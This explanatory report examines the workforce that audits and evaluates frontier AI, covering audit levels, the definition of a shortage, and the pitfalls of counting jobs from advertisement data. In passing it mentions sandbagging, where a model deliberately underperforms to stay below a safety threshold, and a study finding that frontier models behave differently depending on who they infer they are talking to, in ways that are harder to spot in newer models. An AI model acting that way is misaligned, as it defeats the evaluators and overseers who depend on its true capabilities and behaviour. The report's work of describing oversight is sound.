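# Measuring and growing the workforce able to oversee advanced AI systems

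## Who oversees advanced AI, and what a shortage of them would mean

The AI oversight workforce consists of the people who test, audit, monitor or regulate AI systems and can act on what they find. The field has been small, and much of its work has depended on invitations from AI developers. During 2026 governments began to rely on it. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). In July Illinois passed a law under which auditors will check whether developers keep their own promises, and Massachusetts legislators are working on a stricter one.

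Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff the independent verification organisations a strict auditing regime would need. These organisations assess AI developers and belong to neither the industry nor the government. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one".

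It is hard to establish how small this workforce is, partly because people use one name for several kinds of work. A CalMatters story that Lost Coast Outpost carried in 2026, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All*, uses "evaluators" for everyone who audits AI systems. At least three occupations fall under that label or close to it, and someone good at one may be of little use in another.

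### Evaluators, auditors and governance staff

Frontier evaluators test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. An evaluator might give a model hacking tasks and record which it completes, try to get past its safeguards (red-teaming), or look for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms and so stays below a safety threshold. Some of the work starts before there is a finished system to test. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* has a separate category for audits of training design, which cover the training data, the computing power and the plan for the experiment. Evaluators need machine-learning engineering skills and good judgement about experiments, plus knowledge of biology or computer security when they test for dangers in those fields. Typical employers are non-profits such as METR and Transluce, the government AI institutes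 in Britain and the United States, and the companies that develop the models.

Many other firms evaluate AI products for clients, including the defence contractor Booz Allen. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained to Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations measure only performance and not, for instance, how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Experience of measuring how well a model codes is useful, but not enough to make someone a frontier evaluator.

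Compliance auditors check whether a developer has followed a law, a standard or its own published commitments. They read policies, sample records, interview staff and decide whether the evidence supports the company's claims. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* compares them to financial accounting firms. Accounting firms, law firms and cybersecurity assessors already employ people who do this work in other fields. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessor Schellman, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that technical evaluators understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals understand governance, internal controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. Schellman sells AI assurance, so Desai has an interest in assurance professionals having a role.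 The admission that they can't cover the technical half is more believable because it runs against that interest.

AI governance staff manage AI risk, policy and legal compliance inside organisations that build or use AI. They write the internal rules, track which AI systems the organisation runs, assess new uses before launch and prepare much of the paperwork that auditors later read. Their skills tend to be in law, policy and risk management. Any bank, hospital or software company may employ them, so this group could grow very large without adding anyone able to test a frontier model.

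Adding the three together gives a number with no practical use. Under the Massachusetts bill, for example, developers would face a compliance audit once a year and an evaluation for catastrophic risk roughly every four months. More accountants would help with the audit but hardly at all with the evaluations.

### What a frontier AI audit is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a January paper with more than forty authors, gives the most detailed description of the job. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, co-founded AVERI, a non-profit that works on standards for such audits. Several co-authors work for evaluators that would presumably be hired to do some of them.

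They define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous examination by a third party that has deep and secure access to information the developer doesn't publish. The auditor verifies what the developer claims about safety and security, and evaluates how its systems and practices compare with the relevant standards. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a stated amount of training compute. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. The risks in scope are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. A company's internal audit department doesn't qualify as a third party, even if it has some independence from the product teams.

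Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should cover the whole company, not just a model, to avoid what they call abstraction errors, where an auditor assesses one part correctly but misjudges the overall risk. For example, a flagship chatbot can be well controlled while an internal research tool has much broader permissions. A developer may also protect its public product carefully but store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) insecurely, so that a thief could run the model without the product's safeguards.

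Not every audit can go equally deep, so the paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The cost estimates are the authors' own rough guesses, given "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Typical length | Access | Who does it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | One evaluation organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 |
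| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of model internals; samples of training logs; compute and decision records; interviews across departments | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors where needed | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors and many subcontractors | Several million dollars a year |
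| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and short-notice inspections | Multiple independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely trust the company's statements. They run their own private tests, do some red-teaming and read what the company provides. A competent team of frontier evaluators can do this work, which will catch dangerous abilities that standard methods reveal but not anything the company has chosen to hide.

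The mix of people changes at AAL-2. Auditors now repeat a sample of the company's internal tests to see whether staff ran them as described, confirm that the model they are examining is the one customers get, and search the model's internals for sandbagging. They also review release checklists and escalation logs, and ask staff how they make decisions in practice. The work therefore requires both evaluators and compliance auditors, often security and biosafety specialists, and a lead auditor who can take responsibility for the whole audit.

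AAL-3 adds extensive interpretability work (the study of what goes on inside a model), continuous monitoring and close accounting of computing power. AAL-4 is closer to arms-control verification. It is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, and it requires cryptographers, hardware specialists and people with security clearances who can visit a data centre at short notice.

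The authors recommend AAL-1 as the floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January they counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach AAL-1, thought AAL-2 would become practical by the middle of the year, and judged AAL-4 infeasible for now. The number of people who can audit frontier AI therefore depends on the level of audit. The pool for AAL-1 is small, the pool for AAL-2 must be smaller, and nobody has yet done the work that would qualify a person for AAL-4.

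Some auditors would set the bar higher even for ordinary engagements. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team has to mirror the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a role that the audit team lacks. Taken literally, this would rule out nearly every organisation smaller than a frontier lab. The tiered scheme seems more workable, since a small team can still do something worthwhile, provided it states plainly how much it could not rule out.

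### Advertisements, vacancies, hires, headcount and capacity

Much of the evidence about this workforce comes from labour statistics, which use similar-sounding terms for different quantities. A job advertisement, or posting, is a published notice of a job. A vacancy is a job that an employer is actively trying to fill, whether or not it is advertised. A hire is a person starting work. Headcount is the number of people an organisation employs at a given time, often expressed in full-time equivalents.

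Suppose a non-profit wants two evaluators. It posts one notice for London and another for San Francisco, fills both jobs, and leaves the notices up in case another good candidate applies. It then hires a third person it met at a conference, without advertising the job, and one of its existing staff leaves for an AI company. The non-profit now has two live advertisements, no vacancies, three hires, and two more staff than before. If one of the three hires came from another evaluation organization, the field has gained fewer than two people.

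Headcount still isn't what a legislator needs to know about. That is capacity, the amount of competent oversight the workforce can actually deliver:

capacity = competent people × time × access × authority

Access and authority can be treated as fractions between zero and one. The terms multiply because each is useless without the others. Ten excellent evaluators produce nothing if they have no access to the model, or the wrong kind of access. Chiodo complains that an auditor with a million documents and nobody to talk to is no better off than one with no documents. Authority means freedom to report an unwelcome finding, and some prospect that somebody will have to act on it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told CalMatters that evaluators admit to being careful about what they disclose because "we want them [the developers] to let us back in". Any headcount would include an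 evaluator in that position as one full person, despite their limited authority.

Hiring can increase headcount while reducing capacity, as an example with made-up numbers shows. An organisation has ten competent evaluators, each of whom can spend 40 weeks a year on audits. It hires five graduates who can't yet judge a result on their own, and each takes up eight weeks of an experienced colleague's time in the first year. Headcount rises from 10 to 15, but capacity that year falls from 400 weeks to 360. If all five graduates become competent, capacity will rise to 600 weeks a year, so hiring them was probably sensible, but a law that takes effect in the first year will do so when the organisation's capacity is at its lowest.

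Capacity can also rise without hiring. In October 2026 Anthropic announced employee-like access for six people METR already employed, an arrangement that Irwin also describes. Nobody has a scale for access or authority, so the formula can't give a real figure for the field's capacity. It is useful mainly as a check on anyone who presents a headcount as a measure of capacity.

### What counts as a shortage, and what causes one

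There is a shortage when employers want to hire more qualified people than are available at the pay and conditions on offer. The need for oversight may be enormous, but there is no shortage in this sense where nobody has funded the jobs. METR's case fits the definition. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has said that METR can raise the money but can't find the people, at salaries of up to $503,000, according to a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026).

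"Qualified" here means independent as well as skilled. Many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier AI companies. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few auditors, and suggest that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company under audit while recent lab employees take narrow technical roles. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives already regard the existing evaluation groups as too close to the labs; the companies reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit. A stricter rule on conflicts of interest could immediately create a shortage, even if nobody changed jobs.

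The simplest cause of a shortage is low pay. The people exist but work elsewhere, and the remedy is to offer them more. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body to oversee the auditors, like the board that inspects US financial auditors, partly because it could pay more than a government agency can. Higher pay works fast, but in the short run it mostly moves people between employers. For example, an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, which helped outside evaluation but left Anthropic with one fewer person.

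Training time is a different problem, which arises when plenty of people could learn the work and someone knows how to teach it, but learning it takes months or years. More money will attract trainees but won't make them competent any sooner. It helps to have training places, experienced staff with time to supervise, and a start date that allows for the delay. Brundage and colleagues suggest starting with academics, including graduate students and postdocs, who already have many of the technical skills. In Congress, Representative Sara Jacobs is working on a bill under which the government would do some of the auditing while the independent organisations grow.

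Hardly anyone has some of the necessary skills yet, because the methods don't exist. In August, researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they infer they are talking to. Signs of this sometimes appeared in older models' written reasoning but no longer appear in that of newer models, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko. Higher salaries and training courses can't supply a skill that doesn't exist yet. Developing it will take research and trial audits, and in the meantime auditors have to claim a lower level of assurance.

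The causes overlap, and an employer may not know which one it faces until it raises the salary. If qualified people then apply, the problem was pay, but if the new applicants are bright and need a year of supervision, it was training. METR's experience suggests that pay is not its main obstacle to hiring, though frontier labs may be offering the same people more.

A shortage also needn't leave any jobs empty. Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, worries about auditors "churning out zillions of low-grade audits to meet unrealistic deadlines". The White House accord leaves room for this. Desai points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer. It also sets a December deadline for hiring the auditor but none for finishing the audit, so a company could comply by signing with whichever firm had staff free. The shortage would then show up only in the quality of the audits,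 which is much harder to measure than vacancies.

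## Counting oversight jobs in millions of job advertisements

Official labour statistics don't neatly capture AI work, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out in *Defining the AI Workforce* (2026). Researchers therefore tend to count job advertisements to measure demand for AI workers. Most use data from Lightcast, a company that collects advertisements from the web. Their counts of advertisements for AI ethics and governance jobs in the United States range from about a thousand a year to more than a hundred thousand, mostly because the researchers searched for different words.

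### From web page to dataset

Lightcast has collected job advertisements from more than 220,000 job boards and company websites over the years, according to its *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*. For each site, its staff write a program called a spider that visits regularly and copies every job advertised.

Employers often post the same job on several sites, so Lightcast discards up to 80% of the advertisements its spiders find. Each spider skips advertisements it has already collected from its own site. Lightcast then compares job title, employer, location and other fields across sites, and treats matches within 60 days as one advertisement. One job posted every day for a year on different sites would therefore be counted six times. The rule can also undercount jobs, since an organisation that wants three evaluators with the same title in the same city may add only one to the count.

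Software then reads each advertisement and fills in up to 70 fields, including salary, education, occupation and skills. It assigns occupations using rules written by Lightcast's staff, and uses a machine-learning model only where no rule fits. It identifies skills by looking for entries on a list of more than 33,000. An advertisement expires when the website takes it down, or after 120 days at most.

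Every four weeks Lightcast runs the latest version of this software over all its past advertisements. When it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, the new tag also appeared on advertisements from earlier years. This keeps each series consistent over time, but two reports published a year apart can give different figures for the same month. Lightcast changed its model for recognising skills in November 2025, and according to Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026), it added 24 AI skills for that year's edition. A difference between a figure in an old report and one in a new report may therefore reflect additions to the list of skills.

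The researcher still has to pick out the relevant advertisements. They can select every advertisement in certain occupations, search for particular skills or words, or train software to recognise oversight jobs.

### One word is enough

The most common method is to search the advertisements for AI skills. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts an advertisement as an AI job if any one of the skills listed in full in its appendix appears anywhere in the text. The list includes "machine learning" and "deep learning", but also "interactive kiosk", "screen reader", "sorting algorithm" and "programmatic media buying". Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) charts figures that Lightcast produced with the same one-skill rule.

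By this measure, 2.56% of US advertisements in 2025 were for AI jobs, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, put the share at 4.2% in December 2025, using Indeed's own list of words and advertisements.

A mention of AI may have little to do with the job. Indeed Hiring Lab searched several hundred thousand advertisements for nearly 600 AI keywords and analysed the text around each match. HR Dive reported that about a quarter of the advertisements that mentioned AI gave no clear idea of how anyone would use it, and 14% mentioned using AI in recruitment. Some of those mentions may only be notices that software will help sort applications.

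### The claim of 100,000 professionals a year

The largest count of oversight-like jobs comes from Wiese, Subbu Rathinam and colleagues (2025), in *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market*. They started with Lightcast's US advertisements from 2018 to 2023 and kept the 4,457,851 that matched at least one of 72 AI keywords. They then searched these for 30 ethics keywords and 58 governance keywords. To build the lists, they asked GPT-4 to suggest words, added more from earlier studies, and made revisions over several rounds of expert review.

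The ethics search found 388,107 advertisements and the governance search found 367,439, with 114,913 appearing in both. That makes 640,633 different advertisements, or just under 107,000 a year. The abstract describes the result as more than 100,000 "professionals with expertise in AI ethics and governance" requested annually, while the conclusion correctly refers to "job postings".

A contract with Lightcast prevents the researchers from publishing their keyword lists, but they give examples. The ethics terms included "privacy", "fairness", "transparency" and "accountability", and the governance terms included "compliance", "risk management", "oversight" and "stakeholder engagement". None of these words has to refer to AI, so an advertisement with an AI keyword qualifies if it also mentions "compliance", even if the compliance is with fire regulations.

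The AI keywords are also loose, since their categories include "automate" and "DevOps" (a way of organising software development and release). A factory's advertisement for an engineer to automate a production line and handle compliance with environmental law could count as a request for an AI governance professional. Something like this seems to have happened, because "environmental regulations" was an unusually common skill in the governance set, as was human resource management. Finance and insurance had the highest share of governance advertisements in every year, as one would expect, because the search terms included "compliance" and "risk management", which are both common in that industry.

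Wiese and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that most of these people would not have a title like "AI Governance Lead", that some would spend only part of their time on ethics or governance, and that the analysis doesn't fully separate core specialists from peripheral roles. Their main aim was to learn which skills employers ask for, so that universities could design courses, and a broad search does less harm for that purpose. The trend may also be more reliable than the level, since they applied the same lists to every year. They report that the share of AI advertisements with these skills rose from around 6% in 2018 to around 10% in 2023. (These figures must refer to each set separately, because the two together make up 14% of the AI advertisements.) Some details need care, because the accepted manuscript prints the same five percentages beside different jobs in its tables of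 ethics and governance occupations.

The 100,000 advertisements are nearly useless for planning audits. Even if they were sorted perfectly, most would be for AI governance staff rather than evaluators or auditors, and an advertisement may never lead to a hire.

### Stricter phrases, much smaller counts

Lightcast had published a far lower figure two years earlier. *Few Employers Ask for "Ethical AI" Skills in Job Postings* (Bittle, 2023) counted advertisements that used "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in combination with "ethical", "ethics", "responsible" or "trustworthy". Only 0.47% of 113,568 US AI advertisements in the first part of 2023 met this condition, or about 530. If the rest of the year was similar, the annual total would be around a thousand, a hundredth of the other estimate, which also used Lightcast data.

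Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) searched for phrases such as "responsible AI", "AI ethics", "AI governance" and "AI safety", and found them in an average of 0.9% of AI advertisements across 22 countries and in 1% in the United States. Skills in the AI Index's "AI ethics, governance, and regulations" group appeared in 0.05% of all US advertisements in 2025. In the previous year's edition, this group had only four skills: ethical AI, data sovereignty, AI security and artificial intelligence risk.

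| Source | What the advertisement must contain | Result for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Wiese and colleagues | An AI keyword, plus an ethics or governance keyword anywhere | About 107,000 a year, 2018–2023 |
| Stanford HAI | A skill from the AI ethics, governance and regulations group | 0.05% of all advertisements in 2025, perhaps 20,000 |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | A phrase such as "responsible AI" or "AI governance" | 1% of AI advertisements, March 2025 |
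| Bittle | "AI" in combination with "ethical", "responsible" or similar | 0.47% of AI advertisements, early 2023, about 530 |

The 20,000 is a rough conversion. It assumes about 40 million US advertisements a year, since Lightcast's data held some 39 million for 2023.

These stricter searches probably give a better idea of demand for AI governance staff. In Indeed's US data, the phrases were most common in AI advertisements for legal jobs (3.5%), followed by banking and finance (2.3%) and research and development (2.3%), and were less common in those for technology jobs. This pattern is more consistent with demand for people who write policies and manage legal risk than for people who test models.

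Searching for these phrases also misses some people, since a frontier evaluator's advertisement could include red-teaming, sandbagging and dangerous capabilities but not "responsible AI". A company can also put "responsible AI" in an advertisement because it sounds good. Hiring Lab found no correlation between the strength of a country's AI legislation and how often its AI advertisements used the phrases, and suggested that reputation might explain more. Multinational companies also post much the same text in several countries, which would obscure any effect of national law. The data end in March 2025, so they don't show how employers responded to the audit laws of 2026.

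### AI in privacy advertisements

Many companies have given AI governance to staff who already handled something else, often privacy. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era*, looked for signs of this in US job advertisements on LinkedIn and Indeed. They collected 2,254 between June and August 2025 and kept 1,143, each with one of their search terms in the title and an explicit privacy responsibility in the description. A standard line about applicants' data didn't count.

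The term "artificial intelligence" appeared in 51% of the 1,143 privacy job advertisements, but other figures in the study suggest that AI governance makes up a much smaller share of privacy work. About 6% of the advertisements (68) had "AI" in the title. The researchers used software to group the advertisements by theme, and the two groups most clearly about AI, one on monitoring AI risk and one on the law of AI products, together held 5.6%. Employers asked for the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate in 16 advertisements, compared with 373 for the best-known privacy certificate.

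Searching job titles is a stricter test than searching the full text of advertisements. Pawel Adrjan of Indeed Hiring Lab told Facilities Dive that a separate study of AI jobs used titles because the body of a posting "can mention AI in many different contexts". But a title search misses people such as a privacy lawyer who now spends two days a week on AI under the same title, so the true share probably lies between 6% and 51%.

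Some seemingly unrelated jobs passed both filters. The list of titles includes a "Tobacco Compliance Officer". The researchers labelled one theme "Data Stewardship", but its keywords are "trust", "fiduciary", "insurance", "estate" and "asset", and it looks to an outsider more like a handful of jobs managing family trusts. The researchers read a random sample of 100 advertisements to find missing search terms, not to measure how often the matches were wrong.

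Yener and colleagues warn against treating their findings as evidence of the size or growth of the AI governance workforce. They searched only for privacy jobs, so they would have missed AI governance jobs that other departments advertised separately. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether privacy advertisements mention AI more often than other professional advertisements do.

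### Training software to read the duties

CSET's earlier method was even broader than a keyword search. It selected the occupations involved in AI development and counted everyone in them. By that method, about one in six US job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026 (80 million of 484.6 million) were for AI jobs.

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, replaced the skills list with a classifier, software that learns from examples to sort items into categories. They wanted to count only jobs that require specialised AI knowledge and contribute directly to building AI systems. The classifier found 1.6 million of these in the same 484.6 million advertisements, about 0.3%. For 2025 alone it found 331,445, or 0.8% of that year's advertisements, less than a third of the share Stanford HAI reports from the skills list.

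To build the classifier, experts first read 1,023 advertisements, paying most attention to the duties, and marked 230 as AI development jobs. That was too few to train on, so the team wrote more than 60 rough labelling rules. Some rules were based on wording. For example, the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted in favour, and the title "attorney" counted against. Other rules used a small language model prompted to judge the duties. A statistical program then gave each of 50,000 advertisements a provisional label based on where the rules agreed and disagreed. The team trained the classifier, a fairly simple statistical model, on those labels.

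Judged by the duties they listed, only 52% of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development jobs, compared with 94% of those for machine-learning engineers. A method that counts whole occupations has to include all the data scientists or none of them.

The team tested the classifier on 108 advertisements they had labelled by hand. In the text, they count 45 of these as AI development jobs, leaving 63 others, but the results table swaps the two numbers. The percentages show that the text is right. The classifier found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs, a recall of 95.6%, and correctly rejected 56 of the other 63 advertisements, or 88.9%. Of the 50 it flagged, 43 were correct, a precision of 86%.

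### Why rare jobs are hard to count

Those are good scores, but the precision doesn't carry over to the full dataset, because precision depends heavily on how common the category is. AI development jobs made up 42% of the advertisements in the test, compared with around 0.3% in the full dataset. The team had included extra advertisements that mentioned AI or machine learning so that the classifier would see enough of them, which makes sense for training.

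Let p be the share of all advertisements that truly belong to the category, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of the other advertisements that the classifier wrongly flags. The correct flags are then rp of the total, and the wrong ones are f(1 − p). So:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If 1,000 of a million advertisements are for oversight jobs (p = 0.001), a classifier with CSET's recall of 0.956 finds 956 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other 999,000 (f = 0.001), it makes 999 mistakes. Just over half of the 1,955 advertisements it flags are then wrong, even though it classified 99.9% of the irrelevant ones correctly.

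The table gives the precision for other values, with the same recall throughout.

| True share of advertisements | 1 in 100 wrongly flagged | 1 in 1,000 wrongly flagged | 1 in 10,000 wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 1,000 | 22% | 74% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

In CSET's test the false-positive rate was 7 in 63, or 11%. The rate across all advertisements must be below about 0.3%, because the classifier flagged only 1.6 million of them. At 11%, it would have flagged more than 50 million. The 63 were presumably harder to classify than average, since an advertisement for a nurse or a lorry driver is much easier to reject than one for a software engineer who uses some machine learning.

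"Below 0.3%" is still a wide range. At a false-positive rate of 0.03%, about 9% of the 1.6 million flagged advertisements would be wrong, and at 0.15% nearly half would be. Sixty-three advertisements are too few to tell which rate is closer. Even 3,000 randomly chosen irrelevant advertisements, all correctly rejected, would show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%. It would be much less work to read a random 200 of the 1.6 million, which would give the precision to within about seven percentage points. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita don't report doing this. Their total is surely closer to the truth than 80 million, but its margin of error is wider than the test scores suggest.

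CSET also wasn't trying to find oversight jobs, and its test doesn't measure how well the classifier would find them. Its rules exclude any job that doesn't contribute directly to developing AI systems, however technical the job is. An evaluator at METR would probably be excluded, while someone who runs the same tests inside an AI company might be included because the results feed into the next model. Lawyers and compliance auditors would mostly be excluded. CSET also estimates how many people work in AI development, using a further assumption about how advertisements relate to jobs, and that estimate excludes the same kinds of jobs.

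The bottom row of the table shows the situation a new classifier for frontier evaluator jobs would face. Suppose, for illustration, that employers post 400 such advertisements a year among 40 million. A classifier with CSET's recall that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the other advertisements would find 382 of the 400, but it would also flag about 4,000 advertisements for other jobs.

Searching first for advertisements that mention AI, and running the classifier only on those, would reduce the number of false alarms. There are about a million such advertisements a year by Stanford HAI's measure. The same error rate would then produce about 100 false alarms, and nearly four in five flagged advertisements would be flagged correctly. But the error rate would probably rise, because the search would already have removed the easy cases. If it rose to the 11% seen in CSET's test, there would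 be about 110,000 false alarms.

Frontier evaluators are probably better counted by hand. Few organisations hire them and most are known by name, so one person could read all their careers pages and record what each job involves. AI governance staff work for thousands of employers, so large datasets may be the only way to count them. Researchers who use those datasets should at least publish their word lists and read a random sample of the advertisements they have counted.

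## How closely advertisements follow vacancies, hires and staff numbers

Even a perfect classifier would count only advertisements, and that count can overstate or understate vacancies, hires or headcount. Several researchers have compared advertisements with official statistics. The two match fairly well for large groups of skilled workers, but none of the researchers tested a group as small as frontier evaluators.

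### Comparisons with official statistics

The usual benchmark in the United States is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks thousands of employers how many jobs they have open and how many people they have hired. A job counts as open if the position exists, work could start within 30 days, and the employer is actively recruiting from outside. The Bureau stresses in *Debunking common misconceptions about the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey* (2026) that the figures come from employers, not job boards.

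Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014), in *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, compared JOLTS with advertisements collected by Burning Glass Technologies, which later became part of Lightcast. In June 2013 the company had about 2.7 million live advertisements, while JOLTS showed 3.9 million openings. From this and other months, they concluded that employers posted 60–70% of openings online. This figure is a ratio of two totals, so an advertisement for a job that doesn't exist raises it as much as one for a real job, and an advertisement meant to fill five jobs counts once.

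The share of openings advertised online varied greatly with education. The researchers estimated that employers advertised 80–90% of openings for people with at least a bachelor's degree online, compared with 40–60% of those for people with only a high school diploma. These were "back-of-the-envelope" estimates, and about half the advertisements stated no education requirement, so the researchers had to fill it in from other data. The higher share for graduates makes online advertisements more useful for counting oversight jobs, most of which presumably require a degree. But government, which employs regulators and some of the best-known evaluators, was among the most under-represented sectors.

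Cammeraat and Squicciarini (2021), in *Burning Glass Technologies' data use in policy-relevant analysis*, also found the data most useful for high-skill occupations. They covered six countries from 2010 to 2019, and CSET cites their work as a reason to treat Lightcast's advertisements as representative. But they compared advertisements with employment in each occupation, not with vacancies. An occupation with high turnover needs more advertisements per worker than one in which people stay for decades, so advertisements and employment could be distributed differently across occupations even if Burning Glass had captured every vacancy. They propose weights to correct for the differences between occupations.

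For a closer test, Tsvetkova, D'Amico and colleagues (2024) compared Lightcast's job advertisement data with official vacancy figures in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States in their OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources in large English speaking countries?* The advertisements represented large regions considerably better than they represented industries or occupations. This is a drawback for counting the oversight workforce, because planners most need to know the kind of work. Vermeulen and Gutierrez Amaros (2024) made similar comparisons for ten countries between 2019 and 2022 in a companion paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries?* They note that many countries lack up-to-date official figures broken down by region, sector and occupation, so there is often little to check the advertisements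 against.

The most recent comparison used hiring instead of vacancies. Marissa Hashizume, an economist, took 11.5 million expired advertisements from the National Labor Exchange, a US job bank, and compared their occupations with those of people who changed jobs in 2025. According to LMIontheWeb's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity*, most of the 22 occupational groups had shares within two percentage points of each other. (The study counts 183.8 million job changes, about three times as many hires as JOLTS would suggest for a year, so the shares are more useful than the totals.)

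A gap of two percentage points can be large for a small group. Computer and mathematical jobs made up 7% of the advertisements and 4% of the job changes, so a three-point gap made their share look nearly twice as large as it was. LMIontheWeb attributes much of this to remote work, since an employer may advertise one software job in dozens of states. Evaluation jobs that allow remote work could be overcounted in the same way.

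Indeed Hiring Lab (2024) also reported that Indeed's own advertisements largely match official measures of openings and hires, both overall and by sector. The company has an interest in that result, though the independent studies broadly agree. Researchers can use this kind of data to tell whether demand for software engineers is rising. A count of a few hundred evaluator jobs is much harder to trust, because errors that cancel out across millions of advertisements may not cancel out within one small occupation.

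### Hires without an advertisement

In *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013) found that 41.6% of hires took place at workplaces that had reported no vacancies at the end of the previous month. They used 577,268 monthly JOLTS reports from 2001 to 2006.

Much of this is a matter of timing. A workplace may have no vacancies on 31 March, open a job on 5 April and fill it on 20 April, in which case the survey records a hire but never sees the vacancy. To estimate how often this happens, Davis and colleagues built a model of daily hiring:

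hires today = f × vacancies yesterday

vacancies today = (1 − f)(1 − d) × vacancies yesterday + new vacancies

Here f is the share of vacant jobs that employers fill each working day, and d is the share they abandon. Davis and colleagues assumed that d equals the layoff rate, which let them calculate f and the number of new vacancies from the monthly figures. On average, employers filled 5% of vacant jobs per working day, so a typical vacancy lasted 20 working days.

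In the model, vacancies that opened and closed between two surveys could account for up to 27.4 of the 41.6 percentage points, which leaves about 14% of all hires unexplained. The model may be too simple, but Davis and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that many hires never involve a vacancy as JOLTS defines it. For example, an employer might hire a good candidate who happens to be available, or give a contractor a permanent job.

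The share of hires without an advertisement is probably higher still, because JOLTS counts a job as open even if the employer recruits only by word of mouth. Word of mouth may be all an employer needs in a field where many candidates already know each other. Senior people are especially easy to approach directly. JOLTS may also miss some senior vacancies, because it excludes jobs that can't start within 30 days and senior people may have longer notice periods.

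New organisations are also hard to count, because their founders don't answer advertisements and JOLTS misses most workplaces that have just opened. The survey excludes positions that employers will fill with outside contractors or consultants. When an AI company engages an audit firm, the new demand therefore appears in the statistics only if the audit firm recruits more staff.

Government employers are different because the law often requires them to run a formal search, so most of their hires should follow a vacancy. But Carnevale and colleagues found few of those vacancies in the online data, perhaps because the company's web crawlers missed the sites where these employers advertised.

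### Advertisements without a hire

Advertisements can also overstate the number of vacancies because some are for "ghost jobs". *“Ghost” Job Postings* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) defines these as online postings for positions that don't exist or that employers don't plan to fill immediately. Some are scams, some are real notices that another website copied and never took down, and some are for jobs the employer meant to fill before its plans changed. There are no official statistics on how common ghost jobs are.

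The definition also covers an employer that keeps an advertisement up all year to collect names for future jobs. An evaluation organisation might well do this, and it would really be interested in good candidates even though it had no vacancy.

The better estimates put ghost jobs at around a fifth of advertisements. Greenhouse, which sells recruiting software, classed 18–22% of its clients' postings as ghost jobs in 2024 (Fortune, 2025), 17% in the second quarter of 2025 (ABA Journal) and about 19% in the second quarter of 2026 (Allwork.Space, *Nearly 1 In 5 Job Ads May Be Fake “Ghost Jobs”*, 2026). These figures are consistent, but the Congressional Research Service warns that the firms behind such figures sell hiring services and don't always explain their methods well enough for outsiders to judge them. A posting without a hire also doesn't prove bad faith, because the employer may have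 looked hard and found nobody, which should happen often in a field with a real shortage.

Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, reached a similar figure, up to 21%, using a very different method. He collected 269,347 English-language reviews of job interviews from Glassdoor, a website where people describe employers. He had ChatGPT label some of the reviews for signs of a ghost job, then used those labels to train a smaller language model to classify the rest. He found more signs of ghost jobs at larger firms and in specialised fields.

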